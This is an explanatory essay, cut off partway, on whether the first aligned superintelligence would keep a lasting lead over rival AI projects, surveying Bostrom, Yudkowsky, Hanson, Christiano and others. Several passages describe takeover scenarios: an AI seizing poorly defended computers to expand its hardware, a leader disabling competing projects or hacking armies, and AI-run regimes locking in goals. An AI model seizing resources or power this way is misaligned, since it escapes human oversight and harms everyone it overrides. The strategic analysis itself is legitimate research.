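# Whether the first aligned superintelligence would keep its lead over later AI projects

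## What a lead is and how it can end

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Researchers call it aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers intend. Several companies are openly trying to build one, and the first project to succeed will, for a time, have the only one. People who study this disagree about how long its lead would last. Some expect the lead to grow until no other project can challenge the winner. Others expect rivals to copy, steal, rediscover or buy the same capability, perhaps within months.

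The disagreement matters because many people place their hopes in the first aligned system. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses control, or alignment succeeds and people then use the system to solve all their other problems. Their objection is mostly about timing. A small group could use AI of middling ability to seize a country before any superintelligence existed to prevent it. Some remedies are also available only early on. The United States and China might each accept a deal to share power while neither knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to sign one afterwards.

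Aligning one superintelligence does not align the next one, which a different project may build two years later to serve different people, or may build badly. While the first project is well ahead, its AI may be able to foresee what the later AI could do and prepare a defence. If the later project can catch up, the first can no longer promise that. Lasting protection would then need defences that hold even against an equally capable AI, or some step the first project took while it still led.

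A permanent lead has dangers of its own, so whether a lead would last is a separate question from whether anyone should want it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the humans who control superintelligence among the main risks, and they want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. In the same paper, they suggest that a leading power could build a strong lead so that it has room to slow down during the most chaotic period. Each recommendation is reasonable alone, but the two are in tension.

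### The basic terms

The leader is the project that is ahead in AI, and a follower is any project that is behind it or starts later. A project can be a company, a state or a bloc of allied states.

Compute means the hardware that trains and runs AI, and also the calculations it performs. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without repeating the work that went into it.

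Recursive self-improvement is AI doing research that produces a better AI, which then does that research better. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to those who do not have it, through sale, copying, publication, theft or the movement of people. Much of the argument about AI leads is about which process would run faster.

### Lead time and capability gap

Lead time is how long, in calendar time, a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. People commonly call both "the lead", although one can grow while the other shrinks.

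Suppose the leader has withheld 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower finds 100 new ideas a year. The follower needs three years to reach the leader's current position, so the lead time is three years. If AI speeds up everyone's research tenfold, the follower finds 1,000 ideas a year, and the same gap of 300 ideas gives a lead time of about four months. Even if the leader has meanwhile doubled its withheld ideas to 600, the lead time is only about seven months, four fifths less than the original three years.

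The result depends on the follower's research speeding up along with the leader's. If the follower still found 100 ideas a year, it would take six years to match a hoard of 600.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, once confused the two measures. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that one project could become able to dominate the world even if AI advanced gradually and in many places at once. The leading project would keep some of its innovations private, use them to innovate faster, and so draw further ahead. He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because a growing stock of private ideas does not mean a growing lead in years. When progress speeds up everywhere, the lead in years shrinks unless the stock grows just as fast.

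A shorter lead time does not necessarily make the leader weaker. In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo guessed that a thirty-year technological lead in the industrial era would have been enough to conquer the world, based on how quickly new warships and aircraft made old ones useless. He reasoned that if progress ran ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. On that reasoning, the drop from three years to four months would not weaken the leader, because each month now holds ten times as much progress. Kokotajlo still stood by this conjecture in the review, but he had no data to confirm it. When a reader asked whether the power to dominate might follow the lead in ideas, he answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

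For other purposes, a lead's length in calendar time is what matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not necessarily shorten this by much. A leader that needs two years to agree on a treaty with its rivals can do so within a three-year lead but not a four-month one, however much its laboratories discover.

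Both measures also simplify by treating capability as a single quantity. One reader of Kokotajlo's review proposed separating a broad advantage across many capabilities from a tall one in a single important capability, since projects have different starting points and may have different goals. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, tracks three gaps between a leading and a following bloc, in how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Sytsma adds in a companion post of the same title that a follower who finds a more efficient way to train models may close the gap in capability and still be far behind in use and infrastructure.

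### Three separate questions

Writers on AI leads often conflate three questions: whether the capability gap widens, whether the lead time shortens, and whether the leader could use a temporary lead to stop its rivals for good, so that it wouldn't matter if the lead later shrank.

The gap can widen while the lead time shortens, as the case of the 600 ideas shows. So a chart on which the leader's systems pull away does not prove that followers are falling further behind in time. A follower matching last year's best model does not prove that the gap is closing either, because the leader has had a year to make further progress.

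A leader needs both the means and the will to stop its rivals for good. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive if its holder could halt every other actor's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and could plausibly bring itself to do so. The holder need not use open force. Pimpale's example is an enforceable treaty that sets up a single international AI project and punishes countries that defect, giving the advantage to the project's collective leadership. Kokotajlo's example is a project that aligns its AI, declines to take over the world, and helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. In either case, a lead of a few months could be enough, because the leader would have stopped its rivals before they could catch up.

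A leader can also fail to use its advantage before a rival catches up. Pimpale cites the early Cold War, when the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them and the Soviet Union did not. Both sides knew the advantage would be brief, because spies were helping the Soviet programme. Several American hawks urged a preventive war, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise, and the Soviet Union eventually acquired its own bombers and missiles. This is why Pimpale includes political will in the definition of decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, had kept the ability to dominate separate from the willingness to do it. The difference matters in practice for an aligned leader, because its makers may be the sort of people who would not use the advantage.

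The project's size also matters. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Kokotajlo quotes in his review, agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but thought this much less plausible for a company. He had given one reason in 2014, in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's without serious repercussions. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective, rather than one that went to war with it.

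A short lead also has less drastic uses. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay on American strategy, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) consider a world in which superintelligence is possible, catching up is easy and China is not racing. The United States would then have a brief lead, which it could use either to try to block everyone else or to strengthen its own and its allies' defences and build safeguards against loss of control. Stronger defences would reduce the harm when the lead eroded, though they wouldn't slow the erosion.

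### Ways a lead can end

A lead can end in at least six ways, and several of them can operate at once.

- The follower learns from what the leader publishes or sells: Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that OpenAI's mere announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to reproduce, and a rival that buys access to a model can train its own on the answers, which engineers call distillation.
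- Spies, hackers or departing employees carry off the weights, the code or the know-how.
- The follower makes the same discoveries on its own, working on the same problems from the same public science.
- Imitation gets cheaper, because better hardware, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge bring down the cost of reproducing a capability once somebody has demonstrated it, as Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*.
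- The hardware spreads, whether the follower buys advanced chips or builds an industry that makes them.
- The leader slows down, to test its systems, to obey the law, or because it judges itself far enough ahead to afford the delay.

A follower that steals the leader's weights gets its present model but not the ability to make the next one, for which it still needs researchers, data and compute. Sullivan and Feldman similarly say that a model may be easy to copy, while the hardware, infrastructure and human capital behind it may be much harder to copy. They add that export controls on chips would become close to useless if China developed a workable alternative to American computing hardware.

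The leader also has more control over some of these routes than others. It can stop publishing and selling its innovations, but Kokotajlo's review notes that a project that does so forgoes revenue, and projects that sell theirs may then outcompete it. It can guard its weights better. It can do very little about a rival who works out the same idea independently, and a government acting on its behalf can make imitation harder only for a while. Sytsma's study of counterproliferation concludes that export controls and similar tools buy time but may not contain rivals permanently.

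### Three positions

On one view, the lead would compound because AI that improves itself would advance faster than anyone could copy it. Its owner would eventually have a decisive strategic advantage and could establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent challenges to itself.

On another view, the lead erodes because rivals can invest, imitate the leader and shift resources into AI, so the only uncertainty is how fast they will catch up.

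Sytsma and Forethought both hold that the lead lasts if the feedback that drives the leader forward is faster than the spread of its technology, and wears away if it is not. The outcome therefore depends on quantities that people can try to measure and on how hard the leader works to limit that spread.

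## The case that the first lead becomes permanent

The idea that a first lead would compound goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

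Good compared machines with people, so his argument implies that human intelligence would fall far behind but leaves open what happens when someone else builds a second machine a year later. To show that the first lead would be permanent, later writers had to argue that the intelligence explosion would stay inside one project, that this project could and would stop the others, and that its control would last.

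### Takeoff speed and the number of winners

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked how many projects would come out of such an explosion. He measured the "takeoff" from the moment a machine matches an ordinary adult to the moment one vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Its speed depends on how much skilled design effort goes into improving the system, which he called optimisation power, and on how hard the system is to improve, which he called recalcitrance:

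rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

At some point during the takeoff, which Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the design effort. Each improvement then increases that effort, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low near human level. For instance, a project might lack one crucial insight, and its system might leap far past human ability as soon as somebody supplied it. He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. He also warned that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

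Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether one project gets it depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. He put that gap at a few months to a few years for strategically important technologies in the past. A fast takeoff, lasting days or weeks, would almost certainly finish before the second project had begun its own. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades, several projects would advance together and none would be far enough ahead to dominate. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or a few years, could produce either outcome.

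Bostrom worked through a moderate case in which the takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches even the crossover. Bostrom thought the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, although the two takeoffs overlap.

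In this example, the capability gap widens but the lead time stays at six months. The follower starts six months after the leader and, if nobody interferes, reaches superintelligence six months after it, in month 18. In Bostrom's account, the leader's position becomes permanent because it uses those six months to disable the competing projects.

Bostrom accepted that imitation works against a leader, but he thought this disadvantage might shrink as the lead grew. A follower far behind may not understand the leader's advances, or may lack the technology they run on. The leader may also become able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. An AI that ran its own project would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe, though Bostrom conceded that this benefit would not arrive while humans were still operating the project.

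### Why the gains might stay inside one project

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected many different specialised AIs to trade knowledge and skills. Growth would accelerate across the whole economy, and no single system could race ahead.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI improving itself very slowly could suddenly speed up by acquiring far more hardware, either by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers on the internet. Every later improvement to its code would run on all of the new hardware, and so would produce more further improvements than before. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in some five million years, whereas he imagined an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected another jump once the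 AI understood AI theory well enough to redesign itself. He did not think anyone could calculate the path in advance, and offered only a qualitative prediction.

A companion post, *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, argued that rivals would not share in these gains. Programmers in 2008 built AI systems so differently that no system could use what another had learned, and it was easier to relearn everything from the raw data. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system written on different code. Improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would therefore stay with the AI that made them.

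Yudkowsky presented this as a fact about the field at the time, and said that anyone who expected it to change would have to make the case. The field has since changed considerably. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner 2024), an essay series by a former OpenAI researcher, gives the example of Yi-34B, a Chinese model whose architecture seemed to be essentially that of the American Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. When rivals use nearly the same design, one project's improvement will often work for another. A leader can still keep an improvement secret, but it can no longer rely on incompatible code to stop rivals from using it.

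Yudkowsky's later argument, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), relies less on incompatible designs. He asked how much further improvement an AI would get by reinvesting each gain in itself, and compared this process to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use the letter *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one. In the Chicago pile, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because the growth depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he meant this as an illustration and not as evidence about AI.

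He then described three possibilities for AI. Returns might fall so quickly that self-improvement fizzles out. They might be just high enough to speed up the world economy's present steady growth, with any one AI contributing a tiny fraction. Or they might be so high that the first AI to achieve sustained returns improves vastly before anyone else can respond.

One objection to the third possibility is that the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the others, as it should if knowledge compounds. Yudkowsky's answer was that knowledge leaks between countries. China was then growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia by about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors, by contrast, drew steadily away from chimpanzees, since their genetic improvements never passed into the chimpanzee population. He thought an AI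 project might resemble the human ancestors if there were few competitors, if the leading ones published little, and if one of them found a basic algorithmic improvement and kept it to itself. The leader's technology could then be so far ahead of a competitor only seven days behind that the leader could shut it down or restrict its growth.

Very high returns would make the other conditions matter much less. Yudkowsky imagined an extreme case, which he found implausible, in which a trick yields superintelligence five seconds after its discovery. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and the leader would gain far more by keeping it secret than by selling it, even for a billion dollars.

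Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner mainly because he expected large returns. Part of his evidence was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to reach *Homo erectus*. This suggests that gains in intelligence need not become exponentially harder. It is weak evidence about engineering, though, and he agreed that what is difficult for evolution may not be difficult for engineers, or the reverse.

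In *Test Near, Apply Far*, his contribution to the 2008 debate, Hanson objected to the method itself. He argued that people should test new theories on familiar cases, where they can check them, before applying them to a remote future. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some observers in that position might not have had enough evidence to predict those effects decently. That is a fair defence of speculating, but it doesn't make the estimate of high returns more reliable.

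### How short a lead could be decisive

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. The coalition, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

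Aschenbrenner, much like Kokotajlo, shortened the timescale from decades to years by assuming faster progress. He expected billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and robot factories to build enormous numbers of weapons.

Aschenbrenner went further and called it "plausible" that a lead of only months could be decisive. The Gulf War comparison doesn't support this, because at the same tenfold speed, a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years of ordinary progress. The claim depends on AI jumping from roughly human level to far above it within those months. Aschenbrenner suggested that the first superintelligences might then win before anyone had deployed them widely, for example by shutting down an opponent's armed forces through hacking.

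Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas a future rival might. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear arsenal. He suggested that better sensors could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. As a real example of missile defence, he cited an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1 percent would have meant three nuclear explosions. A leader would therefore need much better defences before it could safely ignore a nuclear-armed rival, and any claim that AI could provide them within a year or two is a guess.

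### From advantage to singleton

A project could hold a decisive advantage and leave its rivals alone. Bostrom, like Pimpale, used the example of the American atomic monopoly, which he said the United States might have used to set up a singleton, either by force or by agreement. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who wanted to threaten or launch a first strike. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have given up its monopoly and a United Nations agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan, seeing that the Soviet Union's opponents could outvote it.

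Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to show less restraint than a human government. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of expanding tenfold, but an AI might value resources in a way that made such a gamble attractive. People also hesitate before drastic and irreversible acts whose results they cannot foresee, and a superintelligence might foresee them better. A single AI also does not have to fear betrayal by fellow conspirators, as people do. If sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can later turn on the remaining twenty-five.

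Superior technology would also let the leader suppress rivals with less harm. Bostrom imagined a country that could disarm all others without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm willingly. If the aim were a fair and representative world government, he was not sure anyone would have a convincing moral objection.

Parts of this argument apply poorly to an aligned superintelligence, because its human makers may dislike risking everything they have and may distrust each other. They would still have the better foresight and the lower cost.

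### Why control might not lapse

A regime that suppressed every current rival could still lose its lead by collapsing. Aschenbrenner noted that no past dictatorship had lasted forever, but thought superintelligence could remove nearly all the historical causes of collapse. Robotic soldiers and police programmed to obey one leader would not stage a coup or side with a rebellion, and AI systems could assess each citizen for signs of dissent.

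Loyal robots would not stop the ruler from dying, or the ruler's successors from wanting something else. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how a regime's goals might nevertheless survive. People hand down values imperfectly, because each generation reinterprets the founding documents or stops believing in them. Computers can store an AI's goals as data and copy them exactly. An institution run by AI could keep many copies in different places and use error correction, comparing the copies to detect and reverse accidental changes. It could also restore a system that had drifted from its original purpose. The paper argues that such an institution could, with high probability, competently pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

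Their claim is about what would be technically feasible, and it assumes that the institution can defend itself, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together and gave it the means. Copying and error correction protect an AI's goals from accidental change, but they don't help it defeat a rival. If two projects each had an AI with perfectly stable goals, both sets of goals could last, and a divided world could be as durable as a united one. Digital storage therefore makes a singleton last longer once it exists, but doesn't make one more likely to arise.

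Exact preservation would also preserve mistakes. Aschenbrenner defended democracy partly because he did not know what the right values were and thought societies need ways to correct their errors. A well-meaning leader who locked in today's best judgement would prevent everyone who came later from correcting it.

### Which premises are in dispute

The case relies heavily on rapid self-improvement, a step many early readers doubted. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group post on Bostrom's takeoff chapter, described the argument for a relatively fast takeoff as one of the most controversial in the book, and the post's author did not think it held. In the discussion of the following chapter, Grace observed that before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leader's system comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world is therefore probably improving about as fast during that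 period, so an early start may not create much of a gap.

Christiano, in the same discussion, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He pointed out that if a team with the billion-dollar budget that participants had discussed became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Ten years later, Aschenbrenner wrote about training clusters that cost more than $100 billion, and a project on that scale would need only a hundredfold rise to reach the same output. Kokotajlo, in the 2019 argument that he later withdrew, tried to reach Bostrom's conclusion from a gradual takeoff instead.

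The case also depends on there being few leaks, but Aschenbrenner, one of its strongest advocates, wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could infiltrate them with little trouble. If China stole the weights of an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might overtake the original leader if it took fewer precautions. A single stolen copy would help a thief more if AI could improve itself quickly.

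Lastly, the leader must be willing to act while it is still ahead, and an aligned project may have less time to do so because it may use part of its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have that option, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get better assurance that the systems were under control. In Bostrom's example, the leader starts six months ahead, so that delay would use up the entire lead.

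## The case that leads erode

Someone can expect AI to transform the world quickly and still doubt that the first project would stay ahead. Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thought past changes in economic growth were reason enough to watch for another within a century, after which the world economy might grow a hundred or a thousand times faster. He doubted that one small project could capture all of that growth.

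### Many small improvements

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that builds tools for improving its own tools, and asked what would persuade an investor to back it. UberTool would keep its main improvements private until its costs were low enough for it to take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but these inventions did not make the team radically more productive, even at inventing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have saved it, because useful tools take thousands of small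 insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools did too little to speed up their own improvement. They helped his engineers, but the engineers still had to do the thinking. An AI that did the research itself would remove that limit, so Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about a laboratory staffed by AI. But such a laboratory might still need thousands of small insights, and this part of Hanson's argument is harder to dismiss.

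Hanson distinguished an AI system's architecture, its few most basic design choices, from its content, the many small features developers can add or swap. If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, and developers share standards, the whole industry could grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. A project could break away only by finding a series of powerful architectural ideas. Hanson thought even twenty ideas that each doubled a system's effectiveness, making it about a million times better, would be nowhere near enough. He had seen no sign of such a series in AI research, where he mostly saw people recombining a few old designs.

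Hanson also disputed the comparison with human evolution that Yudkowsky relied on. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear break in its architecture.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject after DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that one big advance should change the overall estimate no more than one big earthquake changes estimates of how often earthquakes happen, though two in a row would count for more. He proposed testing whether AI progress comes in unusually large steps by checking whether a few AI papers collect an unusually large share of citations, and he expected that they would not. Citations are a rough measure,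 and Hanson noted that they might follow the rank of an advance rather than its size. Even if AI is an ordinary field, ordinary fields have occasional big advances, and a leader needs only one at the right moment to stay ahead.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a new kind of AI will replace today's language models, and that taking it from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence may need no more than 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario built on today's methods, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. On Byrnes's estimate, the takeoff would be sharp and local even if the AI never improved itself. He admits that his view is unusual and that language models have developed very differently. A new method would probably work first on the largest computing clusters, in which case a well-funded project would get it working before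 a small one, and other well-funded projects could follow.

### The price of isolation

Hanson thought futurists underestimate how much people depend on each other. Advances in one part of the world rely on advances everywhere else. Small isolated groups keep getting more capable, but small groups that trade remain far ahead of them. Grace similarly argued in her reading-group post that the inventor of writing would have been unwise to hoard it to seize power alone, even though it might have looked like an excellent tool for rapid self-improvement.

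However, a project can keep its own discoveries secret and still read everyone else's. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compared rival projects to cars and public research to a wind that pushes all of them along. If the leader finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research, then public research accounts for most of everyone's progress.

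How far ahead a leader can get by not publishing depends on its share of new ideas. Suppose the world finds 100 new ideas a year, and everyone publishes except the leader. If the leader finds 10 of them, then after a year a follower has 90 and, at the same pace, needs about six more weeks to reach 100. If the leader finds 30, the follower has 70 and needs about five more months. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He didn't derive the 30 percent figure. The leader's benefit would shrink if the others stopped publishing and shared only among themselves.

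Yudkowsky thought an advanced AI might depend on outsiders much less than a human firm does. He pointed out that a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own processors, although sending them to distant specialised machines would cost almost nothing. He also thought the largest gains from automation come once no human step remains to slow the others down. Hanson answered that one group need not automate everything, because each group could automate one part of production and trade with the rest. A superintelligence with enough compute might reproduce some of that division of labour internally by running many copies of itself on different tasks.

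Hanson worried that talk of a race could itself stop the trade that keeps rivals close. A project that believes it is in a total war will refuse to share its technology, others will do the same, and the belief will come true. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen with technologies where a project would pull ahead by keeping its improvements private but not by sharing them. He thought AI was different because, even if every project shared everything up to a given day, one of them could make the next discovery and have the option of taking over the world. Hanson did not think Yudkowsky had shown why AI should be so unlike every earlier technology.

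### Weaker AI comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued for a more gradual arrival of very powerful AI. Working out how to do something slightly badly is usually easier than working out how to do it well, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. That version would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the more powerful one would bring. The first project to build a very powerful AI would therefore face rivals who already had something close to it.

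Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", although AI would change the world earlier than it would in a sudden breakthrough. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicts that world output will double over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, which is very fast by historical standards. Alexander also reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

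In Christiano's argument, followers could prevent domination even if they always stayed a little behind the leader. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, interprets the argument to mean that runners-up with nearly equal AI could fight back fairly effectively and would soon reach the winner's present capability, though the winner would have advanced further by then.

The same page suggests that the argument could fail if progress were gradual until AI was slightly below human level in general intelligence, and then jumped. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky offered the analogy that a chimpanzee shares 95 percent of human DNA but cannot understand 95 percent of what a human can, and that four chimpanzees do not add up to a person. If AI had a similar threshold, a system just below it might be nearly useless against one just above it.

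Christiano's premise also covers only the order in which AIs are built, not who owns them. The slightly weaker AI might be the leader's own previous model, which no rival has. To conclude that many groups will have it, he needs a reason for the technology to spread. He gave one in 2014, in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that a technology becomes more useful when deployed at larger scale, so a small group will usually sell or lease what it has. But a project could keep its AI private if it expected to gain more that way, so the argument depends partly on how far behind the leader its rivals are.

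### Companies and great powers

In 2014, Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar project would need something like a ten-thousandfold rise in productivity. He reasoned that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage in technology is larger than its disadvantage in size. One participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world, since it could target something small but crucial, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano replied that a thief has to be better at theft than everyone else, and that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which needs heavy investment in people and equipment. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well against the unprepared world of 2014, but he expected the world to be better prepared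 by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

Christiano thought a surprise could make AI an exception. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent of them. If people saw the change coming, they would buy or build that capacity beforehand. Christiano considered such a surprise unlikely and thought clearer communication could make it even less likely. The enormous sums since invested in AI support his view, because investors who expect AI to be extremely valuable are harder to surprise.

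Christiano conceded that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, and added that this would tend to happen over shorter and shorter periods if economic and technological progress sped up. His argument that leads erode therefore applies much more strongly to a company than to a large country, and a company may not stay independent. Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. If the government took over the leading company, the project would have a great power's resources and armed forces behind it.

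### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. It argues that adoption is limited by how fast people, firms and laws can change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Electric power, for example, took decades to raise factory productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. On this view, a breakthrough in one laboratory would not quickly lead to economic or military dominance, and rivals would have time to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the knowledge needed to build capable models is already too widespread to be confined to a few trusted developers.

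Slow adoption would delay followers too, so a country that reorganised faster than its rivals could still pull ahead. Some uses of AI also need very little adoption, such as a laboratory using its AI only for AI research, with no customers to persuade or factories to redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to exceed people as drastically as the idea of superintelligence assumes. A system that did might help to redesign factories, but construction and permits would still take time.

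### Combining against the leader

Followers can also pool their resources. Christiano accepted that a leader at war might refuse to sell its technology because the buyer could become an enemy. But he expected coalitions to form and share technology on an increasing scale until at most a handful of factions remained. If a leader had 40 percent of the world's AI capacity and three followers had 20 percent each, the followers together would have 50 percent more capacity than the leader.

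However, followers who combine their capacity still lack the leader's secrets, and three followers who had made the same discoveries would gain less from pooling them than three who had made different ones. Extra researchers also cannot always make up for lost time. Yudkowsky argued that ten thousand people working for one year cannot do what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A leader whose AI thought faster could therefore stay ahead of a much larger coalition.

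The coalition might also form too late, because its members would have to notice the danger, trust each other and agree on terms within the leader's head start. Hanson suggested that AI developers exchange shares in each other's projects earlier, so that the losers would benefit from the winner's success. A leader could also divide its opponents by offering some of them a better deal. Participants in Grace's discussion recalled that many local rebels joined the Spanish against the Aztecs, wrongly expecting to keep a privileged position afterwards. An aligned leader could make a more credible offer, so a coalition might form to support it instead of to oppose it.

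### Secrecy at high speed

If leads tend to grow, someone might have been expected to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo argued that no one did because spies and imitators had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. By contrast, in an AI takeoff, one company could hold the important ideas, and the process might last only a few years or months. Bostrom noted that an automated laboratory would also have fewer employees to poach or bribe.

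One of Kokotajlo's readers added that research might speed up much more than spying. If a secret took a year to leak and research ran ten times faster than before, the leader would have ten years' worth of ordinary progress that nobody else had seen. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink in calendar time as everyone's research speeds up. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in the past.

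Secrecy cannot stop a follower whose AI is nearly as good from finding the same ideas. A lead of a few months could still matter at the speed such AIs work, but whether the leader could disarm the follower depends on what it discovers in those months and whether it can build and deploy the results in time.

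## The case that it depends on feedback outpacing diffusion

On the third view of AI leads, the useful work is to find out what would make the leader's feedback outpace diffusion, or the reverse. In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson took a simple argument for economic dominance and looked for ways it could fail. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a mathematical model of two competing blocs to find the conditions under which the gap between them grows.

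### Why accelerating growth favours the biggest economy

Davidson asked whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent it, and he called his conclusions tentative.

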